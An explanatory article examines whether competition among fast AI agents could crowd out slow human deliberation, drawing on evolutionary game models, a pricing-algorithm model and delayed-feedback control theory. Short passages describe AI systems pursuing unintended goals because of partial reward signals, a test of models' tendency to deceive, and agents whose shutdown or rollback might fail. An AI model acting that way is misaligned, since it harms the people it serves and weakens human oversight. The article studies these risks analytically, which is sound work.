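# How competition among fast AI systems could crowd out human deliberation

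## What the hypothesis claims

The crowding-out hypothesis claims that slow human decision-making loses influence over results when many artificial intelligence (AI) systems act, and react to one another, faster than people can think. A public consultation, a parliamentary debate or a safety review takes weeks or years, while an AI system can change a price, file an objection or answer a rival's move in seconds. Under the hypothesis, this loss of influence, called crowding out, can happen even if no single AI system has a fault.

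### Agents, feedback loops and alignment

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as trading, filing or posting, toward a goal with little step-by-step human direction. Many agents now in use run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes such an agent as working in a loop. The agent plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and starts again. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense.

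A multi-agent system is a set of agents whose actions affect one another, even if they don't exchange messages. Two agents that edit the same calendar or watch the same list of prices form one. Such a system can develop a feedback loop, in which its output returns as input and either amplifies or dampens change. A thermostat dampens change by shutting off the heating when the room warms up. Two pricing programs, each instructed to stay slightly above the other, would amplify it, and the price would climb until somebody noticed. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) gives the 2010 "flash crash" of US share prices as one of the best-known cases of a damaging loop among automated traders.

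Hammond and colleagues use "alignment" to mean the problem of getting an individual AI system to act according to the values and preferences of whoever it acts for. Single-system misalignment occurs when one AI system pursues something other than what its developer or user intends. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues trace this failure to two sources in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024). First, the reward signal that steers training usually captures only part of the intended objective, so a system may learn to satisfy the signal without meeting the objective. Second, training never covers every situation, so a system may pursue the wrong goal in a new one.

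The crowding out of human deliberation is a structural risk, meaning that it can arise from the incentives and interactions among actors without an accident or misuse by any one of them. Hammond and colleagues describe an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. The assistant does what its user wants, but if thousands of people have one, nobody else can book dinner.

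### Four links

The hypothesis breaks into four links, and evidence can support or undercut each one separately.

1. AI agents in the setting react to one another, and not only to people.
2. Reacting first pays, so speed spreads.
3. Slower human procedures lose influence over what happens.
4. Collective outcomes get worse because of that loss.

Imagine, as an invented example, the market for rented flats in a crowded city. Tenants' AI agents apply the minute a listing appears, and landlords' AI agents accept the first complete application. Before long, anyone who wants a flat needs a fast agent. The city's housing committee meets every quarter to hear complaints and adjust the rules, but by each meeting the agents have changed tactics and the complaints are out of date. Flats go to whoever runs the fastest software, and families who needed to live near a particular hospital or school move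 further out.

### Deliberation and delay

Deliberation here means slow decision-making in which people gather information, hear those affected, weigh reasons and can change their minds. The time it takes allows them to collect facts that no single official has, often from people who will live with the result, and gives someone a chance to spot an error before it does damage. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) cites work by the political theorist Landemore that attributes inclusive deliberation's advantage over smaller groups of experts to variety of thinking. It also cites a later finding by Benson that this advantage shrinks as problems grow in scope and complexity.

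Delay, unlike deliberation, has no value of its own. A building application that waits five months and then gets one month of reading and hearings has had one month of deliberation. If software removed the wait, the neighbours would lose nothing. The Brooklyn Rail's *Two Slowness-es of Democracy* (2017) draws much the same distinction between the positive slowness of weighing facts and reasons and the negative slowness of institutions that have stopped working, with the US Congress as the example. A deliberate pause can still be worthwhile if something happens during it. Saward's *Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'* (2015) suggests building formal delays into decision procedures so that the public can comment or officials can run a pilot project.

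People disagree about how far the useful part can shrink. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that understanding unfamiliar views and revising one's own takes time, and that compressing this work sacrifices the change in people's preferences that gives deliberation its democratic value. That seems right when the point is for citizens to change their minds, but much less so when the point is to catch a mistake in a budget, which a quick tool may do as well as a committee. AI may speed up even some of the work of finding agreement. In one experiment, participants often preferred group statements from the "Habermas Machine", an AI system that drafts them from people's opinions and critiques, to those of human mediators.

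### Three routes

Pre-emption happens when fast actors settle a matter before people finish deliberating about it. For example, a family spends the week discussing where to hold a grandmother's birthday dinner on Saturday. They reach agreement on Thursday, but by then AI booking assistants acting for other customers have reserved every table. The family's discussion was sound, but it ended too late to determine where they would eat.

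Overload happens when submissions or events arrive faster than a deliberative body can consider them. A school board might invite comments on a new bus timetable, expecting forty letters, and receive four thousand from parents' AI assistants, most of them relevant. The board still makes the final decision, but it cannot read every comment and misses the one from the only parent who knows about a dangerous crossing. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the software tools available to agents, raises the same possibility for government websites and emergency phone lines. The public-sector version is called agentic flooding, a surge in demand on government services that occurs because AI makes requests easy to produce.

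Delegation under pressure occurs when a person or institution hands decisions to AI because rivals, or the volume of work, leave no time to make them without it. A shopkeeper who reviews her prices on Sunday evenings finds that two online competitors use software to change theirs every few minutes, so she chooses to buy the same software. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for companies, governments and militaries, which may have to deploy AI widely and cut back on expensive human checks or risk losing to those that do. The result resembles what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls passive loss of control, in which broad adoption of AI leads to over-reliance that undermines human control.

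The three routes are useful for sorting cases, but real cases often mix them. The school board may well buy a program to summarise its four thousand letters, which would turn overload into delegation. Still, the routes leave different evidence. Pre-emption can be seen in dates, when a body reaches its decision after the matter has closed. Overload can be seen in backlogs and in the share of submissions that nobody reads. Delegation is harder to see because decisions may come out on time and under an official's name while software makes the choice.

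### Where the idea comes from

The oldest strand is a political argument by the theorist William Scheuerman, who described liberal democracy as "dependent on slow rather than fast passage of time" (quoted in Social Europe's *The challenge of instant democracy*). He starts from the separation of powers, in which legislators can take their time writing general rules for the future, courts look back at what has already happened, and the executive must respond quickly to present events. If society changes faster, rules for the future go out of date sooner, and power shifts toward the executive. Scheuerman (2024) returned to these assumptions about time in *Time and the Separation of Powers*, twenty years after his first book-length treatment of them.

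The sociologist Hartmut Rosa proposed a broader theory of social acceleration. He argues that technology and social arrangements such as jobs and families are changing faster, that people are packing more activity into each day, and that each of these trends drives the others. Politics falls behind because people with diverse interests need time to reach a decision. Rosa calls this mismatch desynchronisation.

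Van Kersbergen, in *High Speed Society, Slow Motion Democracy*, restates the theory as a dilemma. Under rapid change, a democracy can speed up by circumventing democratic procedure, or it can keep its slow procedures and solve problems too late. He expects either choice to deepen public disenchantment. The dilemma arises partly because change produces more matters to decide, which leaves less time for each. A committee with a hundred hours can spend two hours on each of fifty decisions, but only thirty minutes on each of two hundred. A summary of Rosa and Scheuerman from the European Consortium for Political Research (ECPR) includes a third option, which is to slow down the rest of society and accept lower efficiency.

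These theories predate AI agents, and the evidence for them is thin. Van Kersbergen himself reports the criticism that acceleration theory lacks causal and empirical precision. His text is a proposal to measure acceleration and its effects in eight democracies, so the dilemma is best read as a proposition that still needs testing.

The hypothesis also draws on dual-process psychology, which distinguishes automatic processing from controlled processing. Automatic processing is fast and needs little effort but is rigid, while controlled processing is slower and takes more effort but can plan ahead and adapt to circumstances. A driver brakes automatically at a red light but needs controlled processing to find a way around a closed road. Evolutionary models have since examined when quick reactors do better than careful planners. Applying this distinction to societies is an analogy with an important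 limit. A person who reacts too hastily usually suffers the consequences, but in a society one actor can gain from speed while others are harmed by it.

Research on multi-agent AI is the newest strand. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) use the term "emergent behaviour" for behaviour that arises from the interaction of a system's parts and could not be deduced from the parts alone. They distinguish sudden catastrophes, such as a blackout in an AI-run power grid, from slow erosion across society. Crowding out would mostly be a form of slow erosion, which makes it easy to miss. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) connects this newer work with the older worry about democracy. It argues that speeding up technology is like slowing down everything that does not speed up with it, including human thought and rigid institutional schedules. As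 an illustration, it imagines the technological change of 1925 to 2025 happening to people awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

### What would count against it

The hypothesis fails in any setting where agents barely interact. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that deliberately designed coordination among agents was rare at the companies they consulted. Where firms do chain several agents together, one typically hands the task to the next, and often only one is active at a time. *How are AI agents used?* likewise concluded in March 2026 that the structural risks of agents were mostly theoretical and had not yet materialised. These findings are decent evidence that crowding out was not a general condition of business at the time. They are weaker evidence about particular settings, because Reid and colleagues also noted agents that encounter each other through shared documents,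 calendars and code, and consumers' own agents that had begun to turn up as "users" of company services. The test for a given setting is whether a change in one agent's behaviour changes what the others do.

Speed may also bring no advantage. If a landlord collects applications for a week before choosing, applying first doesn't help. A lottery or a sealed bid with a deadline has the same effect. The harm from mistakes can also outweigh the benefit of saving a few seconds. Many of the customer-facing agents that Reid and colleagues describe have a narrow scope and strict guardrails because their owners accept less flexibility to protect their own reputations. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can offset competitive pressure to take risks. However, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that human oversight can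 be costly enough to undermine the main attraction of agents, which is that they work on their own. The relevant evidence is whether slower, more careful agents keep their share of the business.

The main argument against any general loss of influence comes from Saward, who finds no necessary relation between the speed of a process and a state's ability to steer it. Governments can regulate some fast investment decisions, yet they struggle with slow problems such as ageing populations and global warming. A legislature that writes the rules beforehand does not have to move as fast as the trades it governs. This is a strong objection to inferring lost influence from speed alone, but it is weaker where someone must step in while events are under way. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that emergency kill-switches and rollbacks might not work on agents, and that some of their actions are irreversible.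 Evidence that human decision-making bodies still reverse or amend outcomes about as often as they used to, and in time to matter, would count against the hypothesis in such cases.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) instead proposes democratic institutions that act at AI speed through AI representatives, which would use models of what their constituents value. It leaves open how these representatives could remain legitimate when they act too fast for humans to oversee them in real time. If the proposal worked, slow human procedures would still lose influence, but the public might keep much of what those procedures were meant to provide.

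Finally, people may lose influence and be no worse off. The procedure the agents displaced may have mostly added delay, or the agents may make better decisions. Hammond and colleagues note that AI systems could help settle conflicts by searching through more possible solutions or by acting as mediators. A fair test compares results before and after fast agents arrive, or between similar places with and without them, and rules out other causes, such as one misaligned system or an understaffed office. Some people value taking part in decisions for its own sake and count the loss of influence itself as a worse outcome. That view is defensible, but including it in the fourth link would make the link true by definition and therefore untestable.

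## When quick reaction beats careful planning

The second link of the hypothesis is that reacting first gives an advantage, so speed spreads. In four papers since 2015, an overlapping group of psychologists and mathematicians has modeled quick agents and careful planners competing for the same resources. The agents represent people, and none of the papers deals with AI, but the models are useful here because they give exact conditions under which reacting quickly is more successful than planning carefully. An observer can check some of these conditions in a real setting, such as how often two parties want the same thing at the same moment.

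### A contest over food

In *The evolution and devolution of cognitive control* (2015), Tomlin, Rand and colleagues simulated a population of foragers. At each time step, a forager has a small chance of finding food. If it acts automatically, it eats everything at once. If it uses controlled processing, it works out how much to eat now and how much to store, based on its energy, its reserves and how often food has turned up before. Each extra bite adds less energy than the last, so a forager gets more energy from the same food by eating it over time. But if an automatic forager and a controlled one find the same food at the same time, the automatic one takes it all. The results stayed much the same as long as the automatic forager won more than half of these contests.

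Each forager had its own probability of using controlled processing, which started at zero and could rise or fall through small mutations. Foragers with more energy had more offspring. The researchers ran the simulation for 100,000 generations at a range of population sizes and three levels of food abundance. The chance of finding food at each step was 0.005, 0.025 or 0.125 (on average, one find every 200, 40 or 8 steps).

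Crowding favoured quick foragers, because a larger population meant more contests. Abundance favoured them too, because savings matter less to a forager that will soon find another meal. Similarly, someone buying a second-hand bicycle risks little by taking a day to decide in a village where nobody else wants it, but will usually lose it in a city where ten people are watching the listing. And if an equally good bicycle goes on sale every hour, the buyer gains less by choosing carefully.

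In further runs, Tomlin and colleagues let the population grow whenever its members had energy to spare. Where growth was easy, small populations first evolved a high level of planning, because their members had few rivals for food. Planning kept them well fed, so they multiplied, and the resulting crowding brought automatic behaviour back. Where populations struggled even to maintain their size, small ones died out before planning could evolve, and only large ones lasted long enough for planning to take over.

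The rise and fall of planning did not depend on the quick foragers' habit of eating everything at once. It still occurred when the researchers let the automatic rule evolve too, so that quick foragers could inherit a sensible ration. They concluded that the important difference was how soon each could adjust, since a planner adapts within its own lifetime while an automatic rule changes only over generations.

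### Three cases in numbers

Toupo, Strogatz and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary game dynamics of controlled and automatic decision-making*, reduced the contest to a few equations. They divided the population into two fixed types, with a fraction x of planners and a fraction 1 − x of quick agents. In each time step, the chances of getting a good are

p_A = ρ(1 + βx) for a quick (automatic) agent, and

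p_C = ρ(1 − β(1 − x)) for a planner (controlled agent).

The symbol ρ (rho) is the basic chance of finding a good, so a high ρ means a rich world, and β (beta) is the advantage that speed gives in a contest. When β = 0, both types have the same chance, ρ. As β rises, quick agents gain in proportion to the number of planners they can beat, and planners lose in proportion to the number of quick agents. The gap between the two chances is always ρβ. The average over the whole population stays at ρ, so speed moves goods from planners to quick agents without creating new ones.

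The next step is what each type does with its goods. Consuming a fraction z of a good in one time step adds z/(a + z) to an agent's fitness, where a smaller value of a means that returns diminish faster. A quick agent consumes the whole good at once. A planner spreads it evenly over the average wait until the next one. Fitness per time step is then

f_A = p_A/(1 + a) for a quick agent, and

f_C = p_C/(a + p_C) for a planner.

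Planning can make a large difference. With a = 0.15, consuming a good all at once yields 0.87, while consuming it in five equal portions yields 0.57 per portion, or 2.86 in total.

Finally, the replicator equation describes how the mix changes as the more successful type spreads, through either inheritance or imitation:

ẋ = x(f_C − [x f_C + (1 − x) f_A]) = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_A)

Here ẋ is the rate at which the planners' share changes, and the square brackets hold the average fitness of the population. Planners spread when f_C is larger than f_A and decline when it is smaller.

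The table applies these equations to three settings, with a = 0.15 throughout. Each cell gives the planner's fitness first and the quick agent's second. In the columns for 0% and 100% planners, the figure for the absent type is what a lone newcomer of that type would get.

| Setting | 0% planners | 50% planners | 100% planners | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.2, ρ = 0.2 | 0.516 v. 0.174 | 0.545 v. 0.191 | 0.571 v. 0.209 | Planners win at every mix |
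| β = 0.95, ρ = 0.2 | 0.063 v. 0.174 | 0.412 v. 0.257 | 0.571 v. 0.339 | The established type wins |
| β = 0.95, ρ = 0.5 | 0.143 v. 0.435 | 0.636 v. 0.641 | 0.769 v. 0.848 | Quick agents win at every mix |

When goods are scarce and speed gives only a small edge (β = 0.2, ρ = 0.2), the planners make better use of what they get, which easily makes up for the contests they lose.

When goods are just as scarce but speed nearly always wins (β = 0.95, ρ = 0.2), planners take over if they start above 14.1% of the population and disappear if they start below it. A planner surrounded by quick agents gets almost nothing, while one surrounded by other planners does well. A real setting of this kind could stay deliberative for a long time, then shift to quick reaction if careful actors fell below about one in seven.

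When speed nearly always wins and goods are plentiful (β = 0.95, ρ = 0.5), quick agents take over from any starting mix. At an even split, their fitness is only slightly higher than the planners' (0.641 to 0.636), so the mix changes slowly there and an observer could mistake the planners' gradual decline for a stable balance. An all-planner population has a fitness of 0.769, while an all-quick population has 0.435, which is 43% less. Yet throughout the shift, each quick agent does better than the planners around it. This illustrates the hypothesis that speed spreads because it benefits each individual, even though everyone ends up worse off.

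Toupo and colleagues also found that the two types can coexist in rich environments where speed gives little advantage. Each type does better there when it is rare, so neither can drive out the other.

The equations also show that speed would not spread if β = 0, as in a lottery among applicants for a flat. Planners would then win at every mix of planners and fast reactors, for any ρ below 1.

### Why the balance can swing

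The surroundings stay fixed in those three cases. *Cyclical population dynamics of automatic versus controlled processing* (Rand, Tomlin and colleagues, 2017) presents a model in which planners can change their surroundings. Planners have a fitness of 1 − c − w(1 − x), where c is the fixed loss of fitness from thinking, x is the share of planners in the population, and w sets the extra loss that quick agents impose on planners. Quick agents have a fitness of 1 − p, where p is the penalty for failing to plan. The penalty is higher in a harsh world than in a comfortable one.

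Planners make the world more comfortable for everybody, for instance by inventing irrigation, so the penalty falls as they spread. This takes time, which the model represents with a lag τ (tau):

ṗ = ((1 − x) − p)/τ

Behavioral Scientist's *The Rise and Fall of Cognitive Control*, a plain-language account of the model, gives air and water pollution as an example. Careful effort in the twentieth century produced cleaner technology and new laws. The cleaner air and water then hid the need for continued effort, and people began returning to the technologies that had caused the pollution.

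If the world responds promptly, planners spread until planning is only just worthwhile, and the mix settles. With c = 0.5 and w = 0.15, this happens at 41% planners. If the world responds slowly, quick agents keep doing badly even after there are enough planners to improve conditions, so planners spread well past 41%. By the time conditions are comfortable, planning is no longer worthwhile and quick agents take over. They overshoot too, because conditions stay comfortable for a while after most of the planners have gone.

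The mix cycles endlessly if the lag exceeds a critical value,

τ* = (1 − w)²/(cw(1 − c − w)),

which is 27.5 for the numbers above. Rand and colleagues plotted an example with a lag of 50, and it does oscillate. The formula also shows why w has to be positive. When quick agents harm planners, each additional planner makes life easier for the others, and this pushes the mix away from its balance point. The changing environment pulls it back, but if the pull comes too late the mix has already moved too far. Toupo and colleagues found the same need for delay in their own model. In a version where more planners lead to more crowding, with a = 0.8, cycles appeared only when the lag exceeded about 104 time units.

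Cycles also appeared in all five of the more complicated versions that Rand and colleagues tried. In one of these, quick feedback could also produce them if planners profited from the quick agents' haste. The result therefore does not depend on one choice of equation, but this isn't evidence that societies behave this way. The researchers did not fit the models to data, and although they link their cycles to the collapse of past civilisations, they call the empirical evidence "at best suggestive".

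### Contact with everyone

People used to compete mostly with their neighbours. Mosleh, Kyker and colleagues (2020), in *Globalization and the rise and fall of cognitive control*, examined what happens when that changes. They arranged 100 agents in a ring and varied whether each one met only its two neighbours or the entire population. They also varied whether an agent could copy only its neighbours or anyone, and whether only its neighbours' planning or everyone's improved its surroundings.

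In this version, planners receive 1 − c + w(1 − x). The sign of w is reversed from the 2017 model, so a negative w now means that quick agents harm planners, for example by grabbing things first. A positive w means that planners benefit from quick agents, perhaps by selling them things they buy on impulse. Almost any kind of globalisation substantially reduced planning when w was negative, but globalisation could increase planning somewhat when w was positive.

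A simple formula gives the balance point when everyone meets everyone. The following derivation starts from the payoffs and does not come from the paper itself. Without a lag, the penalty for failing to plan is p = 1 − x, so a quick agent receives 1 − p = x. The two types do equally well when

1 − c + w(1 − x) = x,

and solving for x gives

x* = (1 − c + w)/(1 + w).

This is the balance point that Rand and colleagues published, with the sign of w reversed. It applies when 1 − c + w and 1 + w are both positive and x* is no more than 1. The mix returns to x* after a disturbance because planners do worse than quick agents when the planners' share is above x* and better when it is below.

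With a thinking cost of c = 0.2, the planners' share x is 60% when w = −0.5, 80% when w = 0 and about 87% when w = 0.5. These figures are also every agent's payoff, because quick agents receive x and both types do equally well at the balance point. In a population of only planners, each would receive 0.8, so harmful contact at w = −0.5 leaves every agent, including the quick ones, with a quarter less. If w is −0.8 or lower, planners disappear.

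AI agents plausibly widen contact in this way. For example, a small theatre might sell its eighty seats at the box office, mostly to neighbours who take a few days to decide. Once it sells online, those neighbours compete with booking software from anywhere in the country. If the software takes seats they would otherwise have had, w is negative, and the model predicts that the neighbours will choose less carefully, even though none of them has become more impatient.

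It also matters whom agents copy. When they copied only their neighbours, pockets of planners and pockets of quick agents formed, and with a lag in the environment these pockets rose and fell at different times. When agents could copy anyone, the whole population swung together. Mosleh and colleagues warn that fewer pockets of planners would then survive to restart planning after a crash. By the same reasoning, if organisations all adopted the same successful software, fewer examples of other ways of working would remain. The researchers describe their model as highly simplified and make no quantitative predictions from it, so the percentages above only illustrate the logic.

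### When the quick agent can also plan

All four papers treat fast decision-making as rigid and mostly short-sighted. This simplification is fair for human habits but not for current AI, which can respond in seconds or less and still plan well. This mismatch is the most serious objection to applying the models to AI agents.

Toupo and colleagues do not consider a fast planner in their paper, but their equations can show what difference one would make. If a fast planner gets goods at the quick agent's rate, p_A, and uses them as well as a slow planner does, its fitness is p_A/(a + p_A). This is higher than the fitness of either original type whenever speed gives any advantage. In the setting where scarcity had protected slow planners (β = 0.2 and ρ = 0.2), a single fast planner among them has a fitness of 0.615 against their 0.571, so its type spreads until the slow planners are gone.

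But a population made up only of fast planners scores 0.571, the same as the slow planners scored before, because no slower agents are left to beat. The slow planners have lost all their influence but the average result has not changed, so the third link of the hypothesis holds and the fourth fails.

Human deliberation can still lose contests of speed to AI systems, and it will lose more of them as a setting becomes more crowded. But the models' other two predictions, that a population of quick agents ends up poor and that planners and quick agents replace each other in cycles, do not carry over to AI. In the models, planners come back because quick agents let conditions deteriorate. AI agents that plan well might prevent that, and then nothing in the models would bring slow human procedures back.

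The fastest AI agent does not always win, and how far agents combine speed with planning depends on the task. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models of several sizes in a fighting game and a trading simulation. A small model that answered in 195 milliseconds did best in the game. An even smaller one that answered in 142 milliseconds did worse than several slower models, partly because the game could process only about five actions a second. In trading, a much larger model that took 713 milliseconds earned 26.5% in a day, while a mid-sized one that took 386 milliseconds lost about 7%. The trading test covered only two stocks on a single day, so the exact returns mean little.

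In *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters* (2026), a tiny model built only to play the shooting game Doom made each decision in 29 milliseconds. It scored more kills and survived longer than much larger general-purpose models, even when the researchers slowed the pace of decisions to help them. Two models that reasoned at length took 12 and 27 seconds per decision and scored one kill between them. However, better engineering can narrow the gap. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) reports that strong reasoning models tended to lose their advantage in real-time play, but GLM-4.6 kept its advantage when it ran on highly optimised servers. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, describes designs that handle routine decisions with a fast system and pass difficult ones to a slower system.

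These are differences in speed between machines. An AI agent that takes 27 seconds to think will lose at Doom, but it is still much faster than a human committee that meets every quarter.

For competition to favor quick reaction, speed must also improve results. In *Four Bridges* (2026), a game that measures AI models' tendency to deceive, slower models got fewer turns and made their proposals later. But speed was only weakly related to how well models did, so β in the equations was close to zero.

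Fast planning by each agent doesn't guarantee a good result for all of them, either. The restaurant assistants described by Hammond and colleagues each plan well for their own user, but together they leave nobody able to book. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) found a similar effect when AI agents compete for a limited resource such as charging slots. Whether greater sophistication helped or harmed the group depended on the ratio of capacity to the number of agents. When capacity was scarce, more diverse models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) made dangerous overload more likely. Crowding hurts in the foraging model because hasty agents waste food, but here it hurts even when the agents are capable, so the fourth link can hold for a reason that the evolutionary models leave out. Time pressure may add to the problem. In *ROAR*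 (2026), which tested AI agents in multiplayer shooting games, real-time limits lowered every model's average performance and hurt it most in the level that required cooperation.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that handing strategic decisions entirely to superhuman machines might not eliminate delay, because the people with a stake in a decision have varied and unstated preferences that somebody has to find out. For example, a parent who knows about a dangerous crossing can't object to a new bus timetable until she hears about it. An AI agent that skips this step is faster but leaves out part of the deliberation. The paper also warns that fear of an adversary's AI may speed up delegation more than any real advance in capability does. If so, delegation could spread even where β is small, as long as people believe it is large.

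### A pricing algorithm in the quick role

No model published since 2024 seems to set AI agents against human planners in the evolutionary framework. The closest is an economic model in Brown and MacKay's *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (2025), in which two firms sell competing products. One firm can change its price only at fixed intervals, while the other uses an algorithm that responds to each new price before its rival can change it again. The fast firm also commits to the algorithm's rule for many intervals ahead. It therefore both reacts faster and looks further ahead than the slow firm, which considers only its current profit.

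In Brown and MacKay's numerical example, ordinary competition leads both firms to charge 1.00, and a perfect cartel would charge 2.00. If one firm's algorithm reacts instantly and the firm is fully committed to it, the algorithm can charge 1.93 as long as the rival charges 2.15, and undercut the rival at once if it charges any other price near that. The slow firm can do no better than to charge 2.15, so it does. The fast firm's profit rises by 61%, from 0.75 to 1.21, while the slow firm's rises only from 0.75 to 0.76. The extra profit comes from the higher prices customers pay, and Brown and MacKay show that customers can end up worse off than under full collusion.

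Speed alone contributes little to this. If the algorithm reacts instantly but the firm makes no lasting commitment, the fast firm charges 1.05 and the slow one 1.14. Most of the effect comes from combining speed with a plan, which the evolutionary models rule out.

The example also shows a kind of defeat that those models cannot represent, because in them an agent that loses disappears. The slow firm stays in business, sets its own price and earns slightly more than before, but its rival has in effect chosen that price for it. A public body could lose influence in the same way while still meeting, voting and publishing its decisions. The comparison is limited because the model has two firms and one clear measure of success, and its algorithm doesn't need to be AI. The slow firm in the example is short-sighted, but Brown and MacKay find that the fast firm can still raise prices substantially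 when its rival looks ahead.

A fast firm's managers can take months to work out a rule that its software then applies in an instant. A legislature can benefit in the same way by writing rules in advance and automating their enforcement, as long as it can revise the rules before they go out of date.

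## When correction comes too late

The time people have to revise an outdated rule, or correct any other problem, depends on how fast the problem grows. For a simple feedback loop, a short calculation gives this time limit.

### How a loop outruns its correction

Suppose the two pricing programs in the earlier example each respond to the other by setting a price 1% higher. The price doubles after about 70 responses. If the programs respond once a day, their owners have more than two months before that happens. If the programs follow the same rule but respond once a second, the owners have about 70 seconds.

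In a loop like this, the problem grows at a rate proportional to its current size. If x(t) is its size at time t and r is its growth rate, then dx/dt = r·x(t), and the problem doubles every ln(2)/r, or about 0.693/r, units of time.

Now suppose somebody pushes back in proportion to the problem, but with a correction delay τ. This is the time between a change in the process and the moment a response to that change takes effect, so it covers noticing, deciding and acting. The problem then follows

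dx/dt = r·x(t) − k·x(t − τ),

where k is the strength of the correction. Here x is the distance from the desired level, and it can be negative, as when a price falls too low.

While the problem is growing, a late correction is too small. If the problem doubles every 10 minutes and the correction comes 20 minutes late, it fits a problem a quarter of the present size. Once the problem starts to shrink, the correction is too large, because it still fits the bigger problem of 20 minutes ago. It therefore overshoots, and later corrections have to push the other way. If each swing is larger than the last, the corrections are making the problem worse.

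### The longest delay that works

*Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (Kunisch and Rodrigues, 2025) shows that no choice of k can stabilize this process if τ is 1/r or longer.

1. Without a delay, the equation becomes dx/dt = (r − k)·x, so the problem shrinks only if k is larger than r. A delay doesn't relax this requirement. While x grows, its past value is smaller than its present one, so a correction with k no larger than r never catches up.
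2. Fix k above r and lengthen the delay from zero. At first, disturbances still die out. At a critical delay they become a steady swing, x(t) = cos(ωt), where ω (omega) is the speed of the swing. With any longer delay, the swings grow.
3. Putting the steady swing into the equation and matching terms gives r = k·cos(ωτ) and ω = k·sin(ωτ). Together these give rτ = ωτ/tan(ωτ).
4. At the critical delay, ωτ is an angle between 0 and 90 degrees. Measured in radians, such an angle is always smaller than its tangent, so rτ is below 1 whatever the value of k. It approaches 1 as k comes down towards r.

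A value of k that steadies the process therefore exists only if rτ is below 1. Since r is 0.693 divided by the doubling time, the delay must be shorter than about 1.44 doubling times.

Correction can steady a process that doubles every 10 minutes only if the delay is less than about 14 minutes. A committee that needs two days to act can steady only processes that take more than 1.4 days to double. If the housing committee in the earlier example acts on complaints that are three months old, it can steady only problems that take more than about nine weeks to double. The delay may also grow as cases queue up.

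These limits assume the weakest correction that works. For a correction of strength k, the critical delay is arccos(r/k)/√(k² − r²), which shrinks as k increases.

| Strength of correction (k/r) | Longest delay, in doubling times | Longest delay if the problem doubles every 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.35 | 13.5 minutes |
| 1.5 | 1.09 | 10.9 minutes |
| 2 | 0.87 | 8.7 minutes |
| 5 | 0.40 | 4.0 minutes |

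Acting late and then overreacting is thus a bad combination. With a 12-minute delay in the 10-minute case, the correction strength k has to lie between 1 and 1.31 times the growth rate r. Underestimating the growth rate may lead to a correction too weak to stop the problem, while overestimating it by a third will set off growing swings.

### Forecasts and safety margins

A better corrector can use trends and its own past actions as well as a single old reading. Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2018), in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*, report that the best fixed linear controller of this kind can tolerate a delay of up to 2/r, or about 2.9 doubling times, in a process like this one.

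Kunisch and Rodrigues base corrections on a forecast of the process's state when the correction takes effect. In this simple equation, a forecast could make up for any delay if the model and measurements were perfect. But an error in the starting measurement grows as fast as the problem does. If the problem doubles every 10 minutes, the error grows fourfold over a 20-minute delay and about 4,000-fold over two hours.

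Practical limits are therefore much tighter than theoretical ones. Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled on the basis of daily test reports?*, asked when a government could control an epidemic by adjusting restrictions to the latest case numbers. To leave a reasonable margin for error, he required rτ to be below 0.156, which means a delay of less than about a quarter of the doubling time. By that standard, a process that doubles every 10 minutes leaves just over two minutes to respond, and the two-day committee can control only processes that double more slowly than about every nine days.

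Casella fitted his model to the first outbreaks in China, Italy, France and the UK. Shortly before full lockdown, cases were doubling every 4.3 to 5.8 days, but the effects of new measures took 9 to 12 days to appear in the reports. He concluded that the epidemic could be finely controlled only if each infected person infected fewer than about 1.1 others. Halving the delay would have raised that limit only to 1.2.

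Lockdowns worked despite the delay because they made the growth rate negative and did not need daily adjustment. Even so, reported active cases peaked at 8 times their level when lockdown began in Italy and 10 times in France. The owners of the two pricing programs could also end their loop at any time by switching one program off, although customers would already have paid the higher prices. Delay is therefore a greater obstacle to fine adjustment than to a drastic stop. A rule set in advance that acts without delay can avoid the problem if somebody foresees the loop.

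### What larger numbers add

So far the growth rate has been taken as given, but it can also arise from the number of agents, even if each agent would stabilize in isolation.

In 1972 the ecologist Robert May asked whether large ecosystems tend to be stable. Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, restates his argument. Suppose a system has S parts, and each returns to its resting state at a rate of 1 when left alone. A fraction C of the possible links between parts exist, and their strengths are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ (sigma). Small disturbances die out if

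σ√(SC) < 1.

Each part responds to about SC others. Because some push it up and others push it down, their combined push grows with the square root of their number. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) explains the exact threshold through the system's eigenvalues, which are the rates at which patterns of disturbance grow or shrink. In a large random system, the eigenvalues fill a disk of radius σ√(SC) centred on −1, and some pattern grows if the disk extends past zero.

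Suppose the typical link strength σ is 0.2 and each agent is affected by about a tenth of the others (C = 0.1). With 100 agents, each is affected by about 10 others and σ√(SC) is 0.63, so the system is stable. With 400 agents, each is affected by about 40 others and σ√(SC) is 1.26, so the system is unstable. The change happens at 250 agents, where σ√(SC) reaches 1. Tests of one agent or a small group would not reveal this instability, because the individual agents and the typical strength of their links stay the same as the system grows.

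The result also bears on the delay condition. With 400 agents, the fastest-growing disturbance grows at a rate of about 0.26 per unit of time, so it doubles roughly every 2.6 units. One unit is about how long a single agent takes to recover from a disturbance. If that is a second, people have only a few seconds to step in.

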